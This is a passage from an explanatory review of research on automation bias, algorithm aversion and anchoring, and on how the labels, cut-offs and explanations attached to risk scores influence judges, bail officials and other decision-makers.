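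Skitka tried several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, some of whom worked in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did putting the word "Verify" next to each instruction. Telling students that they must check every instruction did not help significantly either. Only training that explained automation bias, including both types of error and how to avoid them, made students follow wrong instructions less often. Students with this training still followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. None of the remedies reduced omission errors.

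The West Point comparison is weaker evidence that training helps. The cadets had studied AI and military decision-making, but they were also better at the task and mostly male, and they took the test three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues still found a gap between the cadets and the public after adjusting for practice scores, sex and attitudes to AI, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused it.

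Experience seems to help a little. The pathologists with longer careers, and those who were more confident in their unaided estimates, shifted their estimates less toward the AI's. This would also make them slower to accept a good correction.

The evidence is mixed on whether accountability keeps officials alert to wrong advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites earlier research in which social accountability reduced automation bias, and suggests that this is important for elected judges. But when Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, it had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable, whether or not they had been told they were, did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this may only mean that conscientious people both feel responsible and check their instruments.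 An official who fears blame for a release may also check lenient advice more carefully than harsh advice.

### When people ignore algorithms instead

Other research finds the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to give a machine's advice less weight than its accuracy deserves. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in 2015 that people become less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms human forecasters overall. One of their tasks was to predict how well applicants would do on an MBA programme. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they had some control over its output.

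Logg, Minson and Moore reported in 2019 that people can also prefer algorithms to human advisers, which they called algorithm appreciation. Researchers usually measure the influence of advice with a figure called the weight of advice. It is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people in Logg's experiments moved about 45% of the way toward an algorithm's estimate, compared with about 30% for advice generally. The explanation is that people see algorithms as competent, objective and consistent.

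These findings conflict less than they seem to, because people tend to show appreciation when they have no particular reason to distrust an algorithm, and aversion often appears after they have seen it fail. The type of task also matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias uses diagnostic tasks, such as judging whether an engine is on fire, where a correct answer already exists and a person could in principle find it. Research on algorithm aversion mostly uses forecasts, often of human behaviour. Both people and machines make many visible mistakes when forecasting, and people find the machine's mistakes hard to forgive.

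Bail, parole and child protection decisions are all forecasts, so if this pattern holds, officials should be more averse to the tools' advice than the cockpit experiments suggest. Officials also see some kinds of error more easily than others. A judge may hear about an arrestee who was rated low-risk and then arrested again, but never learns that someone detained on the tool's advice would have been harmless. A judge who loses confidence in a tool because of the errors they see will mainly distrust its lenient recommendations.

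Half of the emissions workers were shown three wrong figures from the AI at the start, yet they accepted later figures just as readily as workers who had started with three correct ones. Beck and colleagues suggest that people either already had firm views about AI or judged each table separately. In the aircraft task, advice from an AI changed slightly more answers than advice from a human analyst, but the difference was not statistically significant in either group. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be a willingness to take advice from anyone who seems knowledgeable.

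Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easy rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This probably overstates their aversion to AI advice. The number of rounds in the calculation matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed with the person's first answer. The 45% therefore seems to count people as rejecting the advice when they were right from the start and kept their answer after the AI agreed.

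### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

Researchers cannot ethically give child protection workers wrong scores, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, once did. In August 2016 the county, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a risk score for calls about suspected child abuse or neglect. Call workers see a score from 1 to 20, based on the family's records in several public databases, and decide whether to screen in the report, which means sending it for investigation. If the score for the risk of a child being removed from home is 18 or higher, the system labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

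For some time after the launch, the software wrongly read some of the inputs as zero. Most scores were still correct or nearly correct, but some were much too low or too high, and nobody had told the workers about the error. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the workers should have seen and compared them with the decisions the workers made up to December 2017.

The workers were good at avoiding omission errors. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15 that should have been higher, they sent almost 60% of reports for investigation, compared with about 30% of other reports in that range. Reports that should have carried the mandatory label were about as likely to be investigated whatever score appeared, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The workers' suspicions were also well founded, since after investigating, social workers opened a case for more than half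 of the families whose score of 11 to 15 was too low, compared with only 15% of the others in that range.

The evidence on commission errors is less reassuring. Workers screened in 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They overrode the mistaken labels more often, even though overriding a label required a supervisor's approval. But the 57% is hard to interpret because many of these families would have had fairly high scores without the fault, and workers might have investigated them anyway. Below the top of the scale, workers investigated reports with inflated scores about as often as reports that correctly received the same score. The inflated scores may have influenced them, or the inflation may usually have been too small to notice.

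Court staff in Maryland sometimes miscalculated the sentence recommended to the judge. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, a study of sentencing there found that judges in violent cases tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low and to discount those that were mistakenly high.

Both results are far below the 65% commission rate in Skitka's experiment, as are the switching rates of zero to 23% in the Dane County and Utah bail trials. The students in that experiment had seconds to respond while holding a joystick in one hand, and they had nothing at stake. The cadets and pathologists are probably a better guide to trained officials, although they, like the students, could check the answer.

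To see what a laboratory rate would mean for an agency, multiply it by how often it can apply:

Added commission errors = share of cases with wrong advice to act × share of those in which the official alone would have been right × rate of giving way

If a tool wrongly recommends intervention in 10% of cases, officials alone would have decided 80% of those correctly, and they follow the wrong advice in a fifth of that 80%, the tool adds 1.6 wrongful interventions per hundred cases. At Skitka's rate of 65%, it would add 5.2. These figures leave out the errors that good advice prevents, which may be more numerous, as they were for the students. Advice counts as wrong here only if the official had information showing it was mistaken. A correctly calculated score does not count as wrong if the person then does something no one expected.

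Officials' ability to catch errors depends heavily on what other information they can see. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the Allegheny workers did well partly because they had heard the call and could open the underlying records, which still showed the correct values for the inputs the software had misread. The workers had also learned to screen calls before the score existed. Someone hired afterwards might never acquire the habit of reading the records first. A non-lawyer magistrate in Texas who received little besides a score and a police report would have far fewer chances to notice that the score was wrong.

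## Anchoring and how far a number pulls an estimate

An official who considers a risk score without simply following it may still shift their own estimate toward it. One reason is anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their estimate toward it, even when the number carries no information. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median answer was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45% when it had stopped at 65.

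The two wheel numbers were 55 points apart and the median answers were 20 points apart, so the answers moved by a little over a third of the difference. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Unlike the wheel number, a risk score deserves some weight, but anchoring is a reason to expect officials to move their estimates further toward the score than the information in it justifies.

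### Two explanations for the pull

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. This can happen even when people produce the starting number themselves. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and then extrapolated, but not nearly far enough.

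In a later version of this theory, people adjust from the starting number until they reach the first value that seems plausible. Suppose an official would find any risk from 15% to 35% plausible for an arrestee. The official would adjust down to 35% from a score of 50%, and up to 15% from a score of 5%.

The other main theory, selective accessibility, holds that people first consider whether the number could be right, which makes them recall facts that fit it. Those facts are still fresh when they form their own estimate. A high score might remind an official of the missed court date in a file, and a low score of the steady job in the same file. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes a test of this theory in which legal professionals considered a high or low sentencing demand in a shoplifting case, then sorted words into incriminating and exculpatory ones. Those given the high demand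 sorted the incriminating words much faster.

If anchoring happens because officials adjust too little from the score, more time and effort should help. If it happens because the score changes what they notice, telling them to read the file again may only give them more reasons to agree with the score.

Neither theory has done well in recent tests. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested the prediction that people who adjust step by step should stay closer to the anchor when they have less time. It found no such effect in four studies with 898 participants. In one study, people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was either double or half the true length. The high hints produced estimates about 1,570 kilometres longer than the low ones, but a time limit made no significant difference. The limit was an imperfect test, since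 people given one finished in about half the time but didn't report feeling more rushed.

Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, also could not reproduce one of the findings that theory rests on. Some researchers had reported anchoring by numbers shown too briefly for people to notice, but Röseler, Schütz and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence against subliminal anchoring*, twice failed to replicate this.

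The anchoring effect is much better established than either explanation. People may also simply assume that anyone who gives them a number has a reason for it. This can't explain the wheel of fortune result, but it probably accounts for much of the influence of a real risk score, and it is often a sensible assumption.

### Sentencing after an irrelevant number

In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested whether legal training protects people from anchoring. In their first experiment, German judges and prosecutors read about a rape case and imagined a journalist calling to ask whether the sentence would be higher or lower than a given figure. The average sentence they gave was 33 months when the journalist mentioned three years and 25 months when the journalist mentioned one year.

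The next experiment asked practising judges and prosecutors, with an average of 13 years' experience, to sentence a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They first read a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. The higher demand led to longer sentences, even though the instructions said the number was random. To remove any doubt about the randomness, the researchers then had junior lawyers produce the demand themselves by throwing dice, which were loaded to give three or nine. The number influenced their sentences too, although 79% of them said afterwards that it was irrelevant to their decision.

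In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe another version in which a computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded either 34 or 12 months. The judges' sentences differed by almost eight months, again a little over a third of the gap between the demands. In the version with the journalist's question, the difference was exactly a third of the gap. Judges who had handled more criminal cases were just as biased in these studies but felt more certain of their decisions.

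The three experiments in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* were small, with 39 to 52 participants each. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), put their effect sizes at 0.83, 0.71 and 0.80. Each figure is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. By convention 0.8 is a large effect, but the margins of error on all three extend almost to zero.

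Combining many experiments gives a more reliable estimate. Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 93 results from 29 studies of legal decisions, with 8,549 participants. Some studies compared people who saw a number with people who saw none, and others compared people who saw a high number with people who saw a low one.

| | Number v no number | High v low number |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.58 | 0.91 |
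| After correcting for unpublished results | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Legal professionals and law students | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Laypeople | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant numbers only | 0.52 | 0.72 |

Researchers are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect. Correcting for this reduces the estimates by about a third, though methods for detecting missing studies are unreliable. Professionals anchored slightly less than laypeople, but the difference could be due to chance. Bystranowski and colleagues call for replications of the original experiments.

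A still larger review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combines 2,601 results from all fields and finds a large average effect of 0.825, which remains large after correction for publication bias. But the effect seems to shrink or disappear when the number is random, when people have an incentive to be accurate, or when they see the number only in passing. The first exception raises doubts about the dice results, but it gives little reason to expect a weaker effect from risk scores, which are not random. The last exception suggests that a recommendation an official must accept or reject will have more influence than a score printed in the corner of a page.

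The legal experiments that Bystranowski and colleagues pooled all measured an amount, such as a prison term or damages. Even a small influence on a judge can lengthen a prison term by a few weeks, but a bail official usually chooses between two options, so the same influence may not change the decision.

### The weight of advice

Written as a formula, the weight of advice mentioned earlier is:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

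A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose an official first puts an arrestee's risk at 20%, sees a score of 50%, and settles on 29%. The weight is (29 − 20) / (50 − 20), or 0.3. If the official imposes cash bail only when the risk is above 30%, the arrestee still gets a signature bond. With a weight of 0.4, the final estimate would be 32% and the official would impose cash bail. The decision changes when the weight is more than one third, because the estimate has to move more than 10 of the 30 points between the official's first estimate and the score.

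The typical weights given earlier, about 0.3 for advice generally and 0.45 for an algorithm's, fall on either side of that tipping point. The difference sounds minor, but it nearly doubles the range of cases that a score of 50% can flip:

| Weight of advice | A first estimate of 20% becomes | First estimates that a score of 50% pushes above 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 29% | 22% to 30% |
| 0.4 | 32% | 17% to 30% |
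| 0.45 | 33.5% | 14% to 30% |
| 0.61 | 38% | 0% to 30% |

An average weight can be misleading, however. Imagine ten officials who start at 20% and see a score of 50%. If each moves three tenths of the way to the score, they finish at 29% and no decision changes. If three of them copy the score and seven ignore it, the average weight is still 0.3, but three decisions change. A forecast therefore has to account for how the weights vary between officials and between cases.

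A high weight, like a high switching rate, does not by itself prove over-reliance. If the official's own estimate and the score are equally accurate and based on separate information, the right weight is 0.5. It is close to 1 if the score uses everything the official knows and combines it better, and close to 0 if the score repeats what an expert has already taken into account correctly.

### Experiments with criminal risk scores

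*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) measured how far a risk score moves people's estimates about real defendants. Green and Chen first built a model from the records of 47,141 felony defendants whom courts had released before trial, so the outcomes were known. The model predicted missed court dates and new arrests from five facts, including age and previous convictions, about as accurately as the PSA does. Then 554 online workers each read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the same risk in steps of 10%. The profiles contained the model's five facts plus race and gender. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw the model's prediction.

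No participant gave an estimate both with and without the score, so Green and Chen could not calculate an ordinary weight of advice. Instead, they compared the two groups' average estimates for each defendant and found that the average had moved 0.61 of the way to the score, twice the usual weight for advice. If bail officials moved that far, a score of 50% would put every arrestee above a 30% threshold, even those the official had first put at 0%. But 0.61 is a poor guide to officials in Dane County and Utah, who deferred to the score in less than a quarter of disagreements. The figure comes from online workers, who had no experience of bail and little besides the score to go on.

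For these workers, though, 0.61 was probably too low. They saw hardly anything that the model had not already used, and the model used the information better. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, people without the score averaged 0.756, people with it averaged 0.786, and the model alone scored 0.807. With a risk of 50% as the cut-off, people wrongly classed 17.7% of harmless defendants as risky without the score and 14.8% with it, compared with 10.1% for the model. Having the score thus closed more than half of the gap between people and the model on the first measure and about two fifths on the second.

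They were also poor judges of their own accuracy and the model's. The more confident people were, the worse they did, and their opinions of the model were unrelated to how well it had performed on the defendants they saw. But they had a fair idea of how much the score had influenced them, which may be surprising given the pilots' false memories of their instruments. So an agency may learn something useful by asking its officials how much they rely on a score.

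The score's influence also varied with the defendant's race. Scores lower than people's unaided estimates moved those estimates about 0.6 of the way toward the score for Black and white defendants alike. Higher scores moved them 0.68 of the way for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. This gap is probably between 0.02 and 0.25, so it may be very small. Part of it arose because people gave more weight to high scores for defendants with many prior convictions, who were more common among Black defendants in the sample. The model had already counted those convictions, so people in effect counted them twice.

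Green and Chen describe the gap as a 26% stronger influence for Black defendants. A high score raised the average risk estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants. A difference of 1.2 points would change a decision only for a defendant very close to the threshold. It would still be unfair, and over thousands of hearings it could affect quite a few people. But because the score improved accuracy by about the same proportion for both groups, an evaluation of accuracy alone could easily miss the problem.

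*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that participants in a 2019 study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. This figure is not directly comparable to the weight of 0.61, because it is a share of all cases, including those in which the advice agreed with the participant. If the advice and the participant disagreed in 30% of cases, as the PSA and the Dane County Commissioner did, then participants would have switched in about 23% of disagreements, which is close to what happened in Dane County.

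### Seeing the score before or after forming a view

The order of events may explain some of the remaining difference. Green and Chen's participants saw the score together with the defendant's profile, before they had committed to a prediction. Those in the study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues were changing predictions they had already made.

Both theories of anchoring imply that a score has more influence when officials see it before making their own estimate. Depending on the theory, they then have to adjust away from the score or they read the rest of the file with it in mind. An official who has already settled on an estimate of 20% has that number as an anchor, and may also be reluctant to admit a mistake.

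There is some direct evidence that an earlier number weakens the effect of a later one. Englich and a colleague varied the order of the lawyers' demands in the shoplifting case. When the prosecutor spoke first, a demand for nine months led to longer sentences than a demand for three. When the defence spoke first and asked for one month, the size of the prosecutor's demand no longer affected the sentences. Bystranowski and colleagues also found a weaker effect when participants saw a competing number (0.40, against 0.63 for a single number), although studies that compared high and low anchors did not show this.

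People don't always process information in the order they receive it. Green and Chen asked participants how they had used the score. Of the 156 who described a strategy, about half had started from the score and adjusted it, while 37% had formed their own view and then taken the score into account. The two groups were equally accurate. Since people chose their own strategies, we can't infer from this what would happen if an agency imposed one, but it suggests that hiding the score until later would not necessarily improve decisions.

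Requiring officials to decide before they see the score would probably reduce its influence. They might catch more wrong scores, but an agency whose officials are less accurate than the tool would lose some of the tool's benefit.

### Wrong numbers in real courtrooms

Englich cites studies of real case files in which judges' sentences closely followed prosecutors' requests. This may reflect anchoring, but prosecutors also request longer sentences in worse cases, so the two would rise and fall together even if judges ignored the requests. To separate a number's influence from that of the facts behind it, researchers need cases where the number is wrong.

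Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) found such cases in the worksheets that courts use to apply sentencing guidelines. A worksheet adds up points for the offence and the offender's record, and the total leads to a recommended sentence. If someone adds the points incorrectly, the judge sees the wrong recommendation even though the facts of the case haven't changed. Researchers can redo the sums and compare defendants who should have had the same recommendation but did not. The errors affected the sentences judges gave, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list the study as evidence of anchoring outside the laboratory.

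In the worksheet study, incorrect numbers affected the judges' sentences even though the judges had real defendants in front of them, lawyers who could object, and the usual reasons to be careful. The dice experiments could not establish this, since their participants sentenced an imaginary shoplifter from a few pages of text. Because the worksheet errors were accidental, the result is also much harder to explain by the seriousness of the cases, although complicated cases may produce more mistakes.

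However, the study doesn't show how much of the effect was anchoring in the psychologists' sense. A guideline recommendation has official authority, and a judge who trusts the worksheet may follow it deliberately. In this study, the Maryland one mentioned earlier, judges in violent cases were also more receptive to mistakes that lowered the recommendation, whereas a simple anchor should pull in both directions. The judges may have been more likely to notice errors that raised it, or they may have welcomed a reason to be lenient.

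Real judges also seem to be influenced by things that nobody presents as advice. In *Judicial Scarring*, Srinivasan (2023) studied felony sentencing in Cook County and estimated that judges give 13% longer sentences after sentencing someone for first-degree murder. The effect was twice as large for defendants who resembled the murderer in race and severity of charge. This resemblance should have made no difference if only the length of the murder sentence mattered, so the earlier case probably also affected how judges saw the later defendants.

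## How labels, cut-offs and explanations make a score persuasive

An official can anchor on a number only if the report shows one. Many reports instead give a label such as "high risk", and some add a reason. How a report presents a prediction can affect decisions even when the prediction stays the same. For example, an official might release someone if the report shows a 10% risk of violence, but detain the same person if it shows that risk as a warning flag.

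### How a probability becomes "high risk"

Anyone who scores at least four of the seven points on the PSA's scale for predicting a new violent arrest gets the violence flag. If the cut-off were three, more people would get the flag, although nobody's predicted risk would change. NACDL's *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a guide from an association of American defence lawyers, calls such categories somewhat arbitrary. "High risk" means a higher predicted risk than that of people in the lower categories, but an official can't tell from the label how much higher.

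A2J Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report* explains that the local framework that turns scores into recommendations also reflects a community's policies and values. A recommendation of cash bail therefore includes a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, and an official could easily mistake that judgment for part of the forecast.

The violence flag sounds more alarming than the rates of new charges and rearrests among people who receive it. Moore, Ferguson and Guerin (2023), *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness?*, studied over 15,000 felony defendants whom courts in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, released before trial. Of those with both the highest risk score and the flag, 7% faced a new violent felony charge and 71% faced no new charge. NACDL reports that police rearrest 8.6% to 11% of flagged people for violence within six months of release.

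The Appeal's *How a tool to help judges may be leading them astray* reports that in Cook County only 1% of flagged people were rearrested for violence, compared with 0.5% of people without the flag. Someone could truthfully tell a judge that flagged people were twice as likely to be rearrested for violence, or that 99% of them were not, and the judge would probably react very differently to the two statements. All these figures cover only people whom judges released. The flagged group as a whole may be more dangerous, because judges may have detained its riskiest members.

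### What people read into a label

In *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023) tested how 309 people who work in American juvenile courts interpret risk labels. About 15% were judges or magistrates, and most of the others were probation officers. Participants read about a 15-year-old boy arrested for the first time, for simple assault. Only the boy's race and risk label varied.

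On average, participants put a boy's chance of committing another crime within a year at 17% if his label was "low", 37% if it was "moderate", and just over 50% if it was "high" or "very high". Individual answers ranged from 0% to 50% for the "low" label and from 0% to about 90% for the "high" label. Two officials who read the same label may therefore infer very different probabilities from it.

Participants also estimated the chance that a young person would commit a violent crime, knowing only the person's risk label. Their average answers were 11% for low risk, 25% for moderate, 43% for high and 57% for very high. Judges gave lower estimates than probation staff but still put the chance for very high risk at 50%. McPhee and colleagues had no actual rates for these categories, so they could not calculate how wrong the answers were. But if bail officials read the PSA's violence flag in the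 same way, they would estimate the risk at about 40% when the true figure is nearer 10%. That error would change the decision of an official whose threshold is 20%.

The labels had much less effect on what participants said they would do. After reading that the boy had tested positive for marijuana while on probation, they gave an average chance of about 10% that they would revoke his probation and send him to a residential facility. Those who thought him ten points more likely to reoffend rated their chance of revoking probation only about two points higher, and the label had no significant effect apart from its influence on these estimates of reoffending. The researchers excluded another 221 people who failed basic questions about the case, including 123 who could not correctly report the boy's risk level, so some people may not have noticed the label.

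Printing the reoffending rate as a percentage might prevent some overestimates. In *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, an experiment with 155 former jurors, participants gave the highest estimates of future violence when they saw no actual reoffending rate. *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* used scores from the Static-99R, a tool for assessing sexual offenders. Laypeople who saw labels rated a man with a high score as more dangerous than one with a low score. Those who saw reoffending rates were less alarmed, but they did not rate the man with the high score as more dangerous.

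Professionals may be less influenced by the format. In *Pretrial risk assessment, risk communication, and racial bias*, 246 people who work in pretrial courts gave similar release recommendations whether they read about the chance of success or of failure, and whether the report used percentages or frequencies such as 20 out of 100. However, the experiment only compared ways of writing a number, so it doesn't show whether officials would respond to a label as strongly as laypeople do.

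### How categories can persuade a rational official

A label can change an official's decisions even if the official understands exactly what it means. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that one person can influence another just by choosing what information that person receives, even if that person is perfectly rational and knows what the first is trying to do.

"Bayesian Persuasion", by Kamenica and Gentzkow, gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. If the prosecutor's investigations always revealed whether a defendant was guilty, the judge would convict 30 defendants out of 100. Instead, the prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant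 is then 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. The prosecutor never lies about a result, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

The designer of a risk report can do something similar by choosing the categories. Suppose a tool sorts 100 arrestees into five groups of 20, with risks of 4%, 8%, 14%, 24% and 40%. The predictions are correct, and the official has no other information about each person. As in the earlier examples, the official considers a wrongful release four times as bad as a wrongful detention, so the threshold for detention is 20%. The average risk is 18%, so without the tool the official would release everyone.

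| What the report shows | Average risk in each category | People detained | Expected cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 0 | 72 |
| Exact percentages | 4%, 8%, 14%, 24%, 40% | 40 | 48 |
| "High risk" for the top group only | 40% and 12.5% | 20 | 52 |
| "High risk" for the top four groups | 21.5% and 4% | 80 | 66 |

In the last column, each wrongful detention counts as 1 and each wrongful release as 4. A designer who wants more detention can put the top four groups in the "high risk" category. Their average risk is 21.5%, so the official detains all 80 people, twice as many as with exact percentages. A designer who wants less detention can apply the label only to the top group, and the official then detains 20.

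The official is right to follow the label in both cases. Even the broad "high risk" category leads to a lower expected cost than no report (66 versus 72). The official would make better decisions with the exact percentages, but the designer has withheld them.

A rational official's beliefs across all 100 people must still average 18%, which limits what the designer can do. If the designer called all five groups "high risk", the official would learn nothing from the label and would let everyone go free.

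The effect also gets weaker as officials learn more. With access to the case files, they could pick out some of the 8% group from the rest of the "high risk" category, and with exact percentages on the report, they could ignore the categories. A committee that chose a broad category out of caution would cause just as many detentions as a designer with an agenda. An agency can check for this problem by calculating the range of risk inside each category as well as the average.

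### Changing priorities as well as beliefs

In the example above, the report changed what the official believed about each arrestee, while the decision threshold stayed at 20%. A score could also change the threshold. Recommendations may appeal to officials partly because they offer protection from blame, but even a score without a recommendation might make officials more cautious by drawing their attention to risk.

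A change in belief and a change in priorities can lead to the same decision, but they raise different issues. An official who learns that an arrestee's risk is 25% rather than 15% is applying the same policy with better information, whereas one who lowers the threshold for detention from 20% to 10% has adopted a new policy that accepts more unnecessary detentions to prevent each crime. Legislators may have approved the tool without intending this change, and making the tool more accurate would not reverse it. More than 100 civil rights and social justice organisations have warned that bail scores could make judges harsher by emphasising risk.

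Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tried to separate the two effects. They analysed answers from 2,140 American online workers, of whom 1,040 considered bail cases and 1,100 considered applications for government home improvement loans. Participants had to weigh risk against the defendant's liberty in the bail cases and against helping low-income applicants in the loan cases.

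Half the participants saw a risk score, given as a percentage without a recommendation. Within each half, a quarter estimated the risk for 40 people and the others made yes-or-no decisions about 30. Green and Chen gave each participant only one of these tasks, because estimating risk might itself have made people pay more attention to it. They used the estimators' average for each defendant or applicant as a measure of how risky the decision-makers believed that person was. They could then compare decisions made with and without the score about people who seemed equally risky.

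| Effect of showing the score | Bail | Home loans |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated risk | 40.6% to 38.9% | 38.5% to 24.3% |
| Share detained or refused a loan | 44.5% to 42.1% | 22.1% to 23.1% |
| Chance of detention or refusal at an estimated risk of 30% | down 6.3 points | up 10.1 points |
| Chance of detention or refusal at an estimated risk of 50% | up 4.7 points | up 21.9 points |

The score made people's estimates more accurate in both tasks, and it also seems to have changed their priorities. In the loan task, participants' estimates of risk fell by 14 points, but they refused about as many applicants as before. Green and Chen calculated that refusals would have fallen from 22.2% to 14.9% if the score had changed only people's beliefs. With the change in priorities included, the figure was 23.2%, so the extra caution cancelled out the benefit to applicants.

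In the bail task, participants became more lenient toward defendants with low estimated risk and harsher toward those with high estimated risk. This change in priorities made decisions more accurate and reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants. The racial gap in detention widened by 1.9 points because more of the Black defendants had high estimated risk.

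A weakness of this design is that it measures belief indirectly. Participants who estimated risk could earn a bonus for accuracy, but those who made decisions could not. If the decision-makers gave the score less attention, their beliefs about loan applicants would have changed less than Green and Chen assumed, and some of the apparent caution would disappear. The bail result could also arise because people who see the same score are likely to agree more about each defendant's risk. Their decisions would then follow the group's average estimate more closely even if their priorities stayed the same. Green and Chen say their data rule out the related explanation that the score just made people more confident in their estimates.

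Participants did not seem to notice any change in themselves. Those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not. An agency that wants to know whether a tool has changed its officials' priorities therefore probably can't find out by asking them.

It is unclear whether judges' priorities change in the same way. Green and Chen describe an earlier experiment in which 340 judges sentenced imaginary defendants. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. But the experiment did not measure what the judges believed about risk, so the assessment could have changed their beliefs, their priorities or both.

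A score may affect beliefs about something it does not measure. In *Justice at Risk?* (2025), participants who read that a defendant was at low risk of reoffending found the defendant's claim of innocence more credible than other participants did. Those who found it more credible were also more likely to choose a not-guilty verdict. The researchers call these findings preliminary and want the experiment repeated with judges.

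### Unreliable scores and visible uncertainty

Professionals who have a detailed file to read may be harder to persuade than online workers. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this with 19,545 real applications to a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models, one trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two, that predicted an applicant's chance of admission about equally well. Each model ranked applicants from 1 to 10, and the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

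The two models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, so the score shown for them depended partly on luck. For these 14,305 applicants, displaying the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The effect did not consistently grow with the gap between the two scores.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions barely depended on which score they saw. The results are less decisive than this suggests, because only about 4% of these applicants got in and the margin of error allows for an increase of about one percentage point in that rate. An increase of that size would improve an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter.

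The officers also had reasons not to rely on the score. They could read essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to where to direct their attention. The experiment cannot show whether they ignored the score or used it while recognising that a 6 and a 7 mean much the same thing. A bail official with a recommendation and a two-page file might behave differently, as the judges who followed miscalculated sentencing worksheets did.

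The two models' disagreement showed how uncertain the scores were, but the officers saw only one score and no margin of error. *Risk Perception and Risk Communication* (2025) tested whether showing uncertainty in the report changes decisions. The 298 participants were judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers from across the United States. Some saw a single estimate of 30%, 40% or 50% for an imaginary defendant, and others saw a range of 30% to 50%. The format made no difference to their release decisions. Participants interpreted the figures subjectively or made up their own criteria for risk, so a margin of error alone probably won't make officials treat a score more carefully.

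### Explanations and written reasons

Designers often add explanations to help people notice when the advice is wrong. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, using tasks at which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. People did better with the AI's help than without it, but explanations did not improve their performance further.

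Whether this kind of persuasion helps an agency depends on how often the tool is right when it disagrees with officials. Suppose the tool is right in 60 of 100 disagreements, and an explanation raises the rate at which officials switch to its advice from 20% to 30%, whether the advice is right or wrong. Officials will then switch to the right decision in six more cases and to the wrong one in four more. If the tool is right in only 40 disagreements, those numbers are reversed and the explanation does harm.

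Some explanations do not persuade. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* tested explanations of the PSA with eight sitting state judges, who thought aloud as they considered cases. The explanations described how the result would change if a fact about the defendant were different. At first, the judges mistook these changes for real ones. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them because their job was to decide about the actual defendant. None of the explanations changed a decision, but eight judges are too few to rule out an effect on others.

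Language models can explain a particular case in fluent prose, more like a colleague would. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, published by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in 2025, reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Written explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

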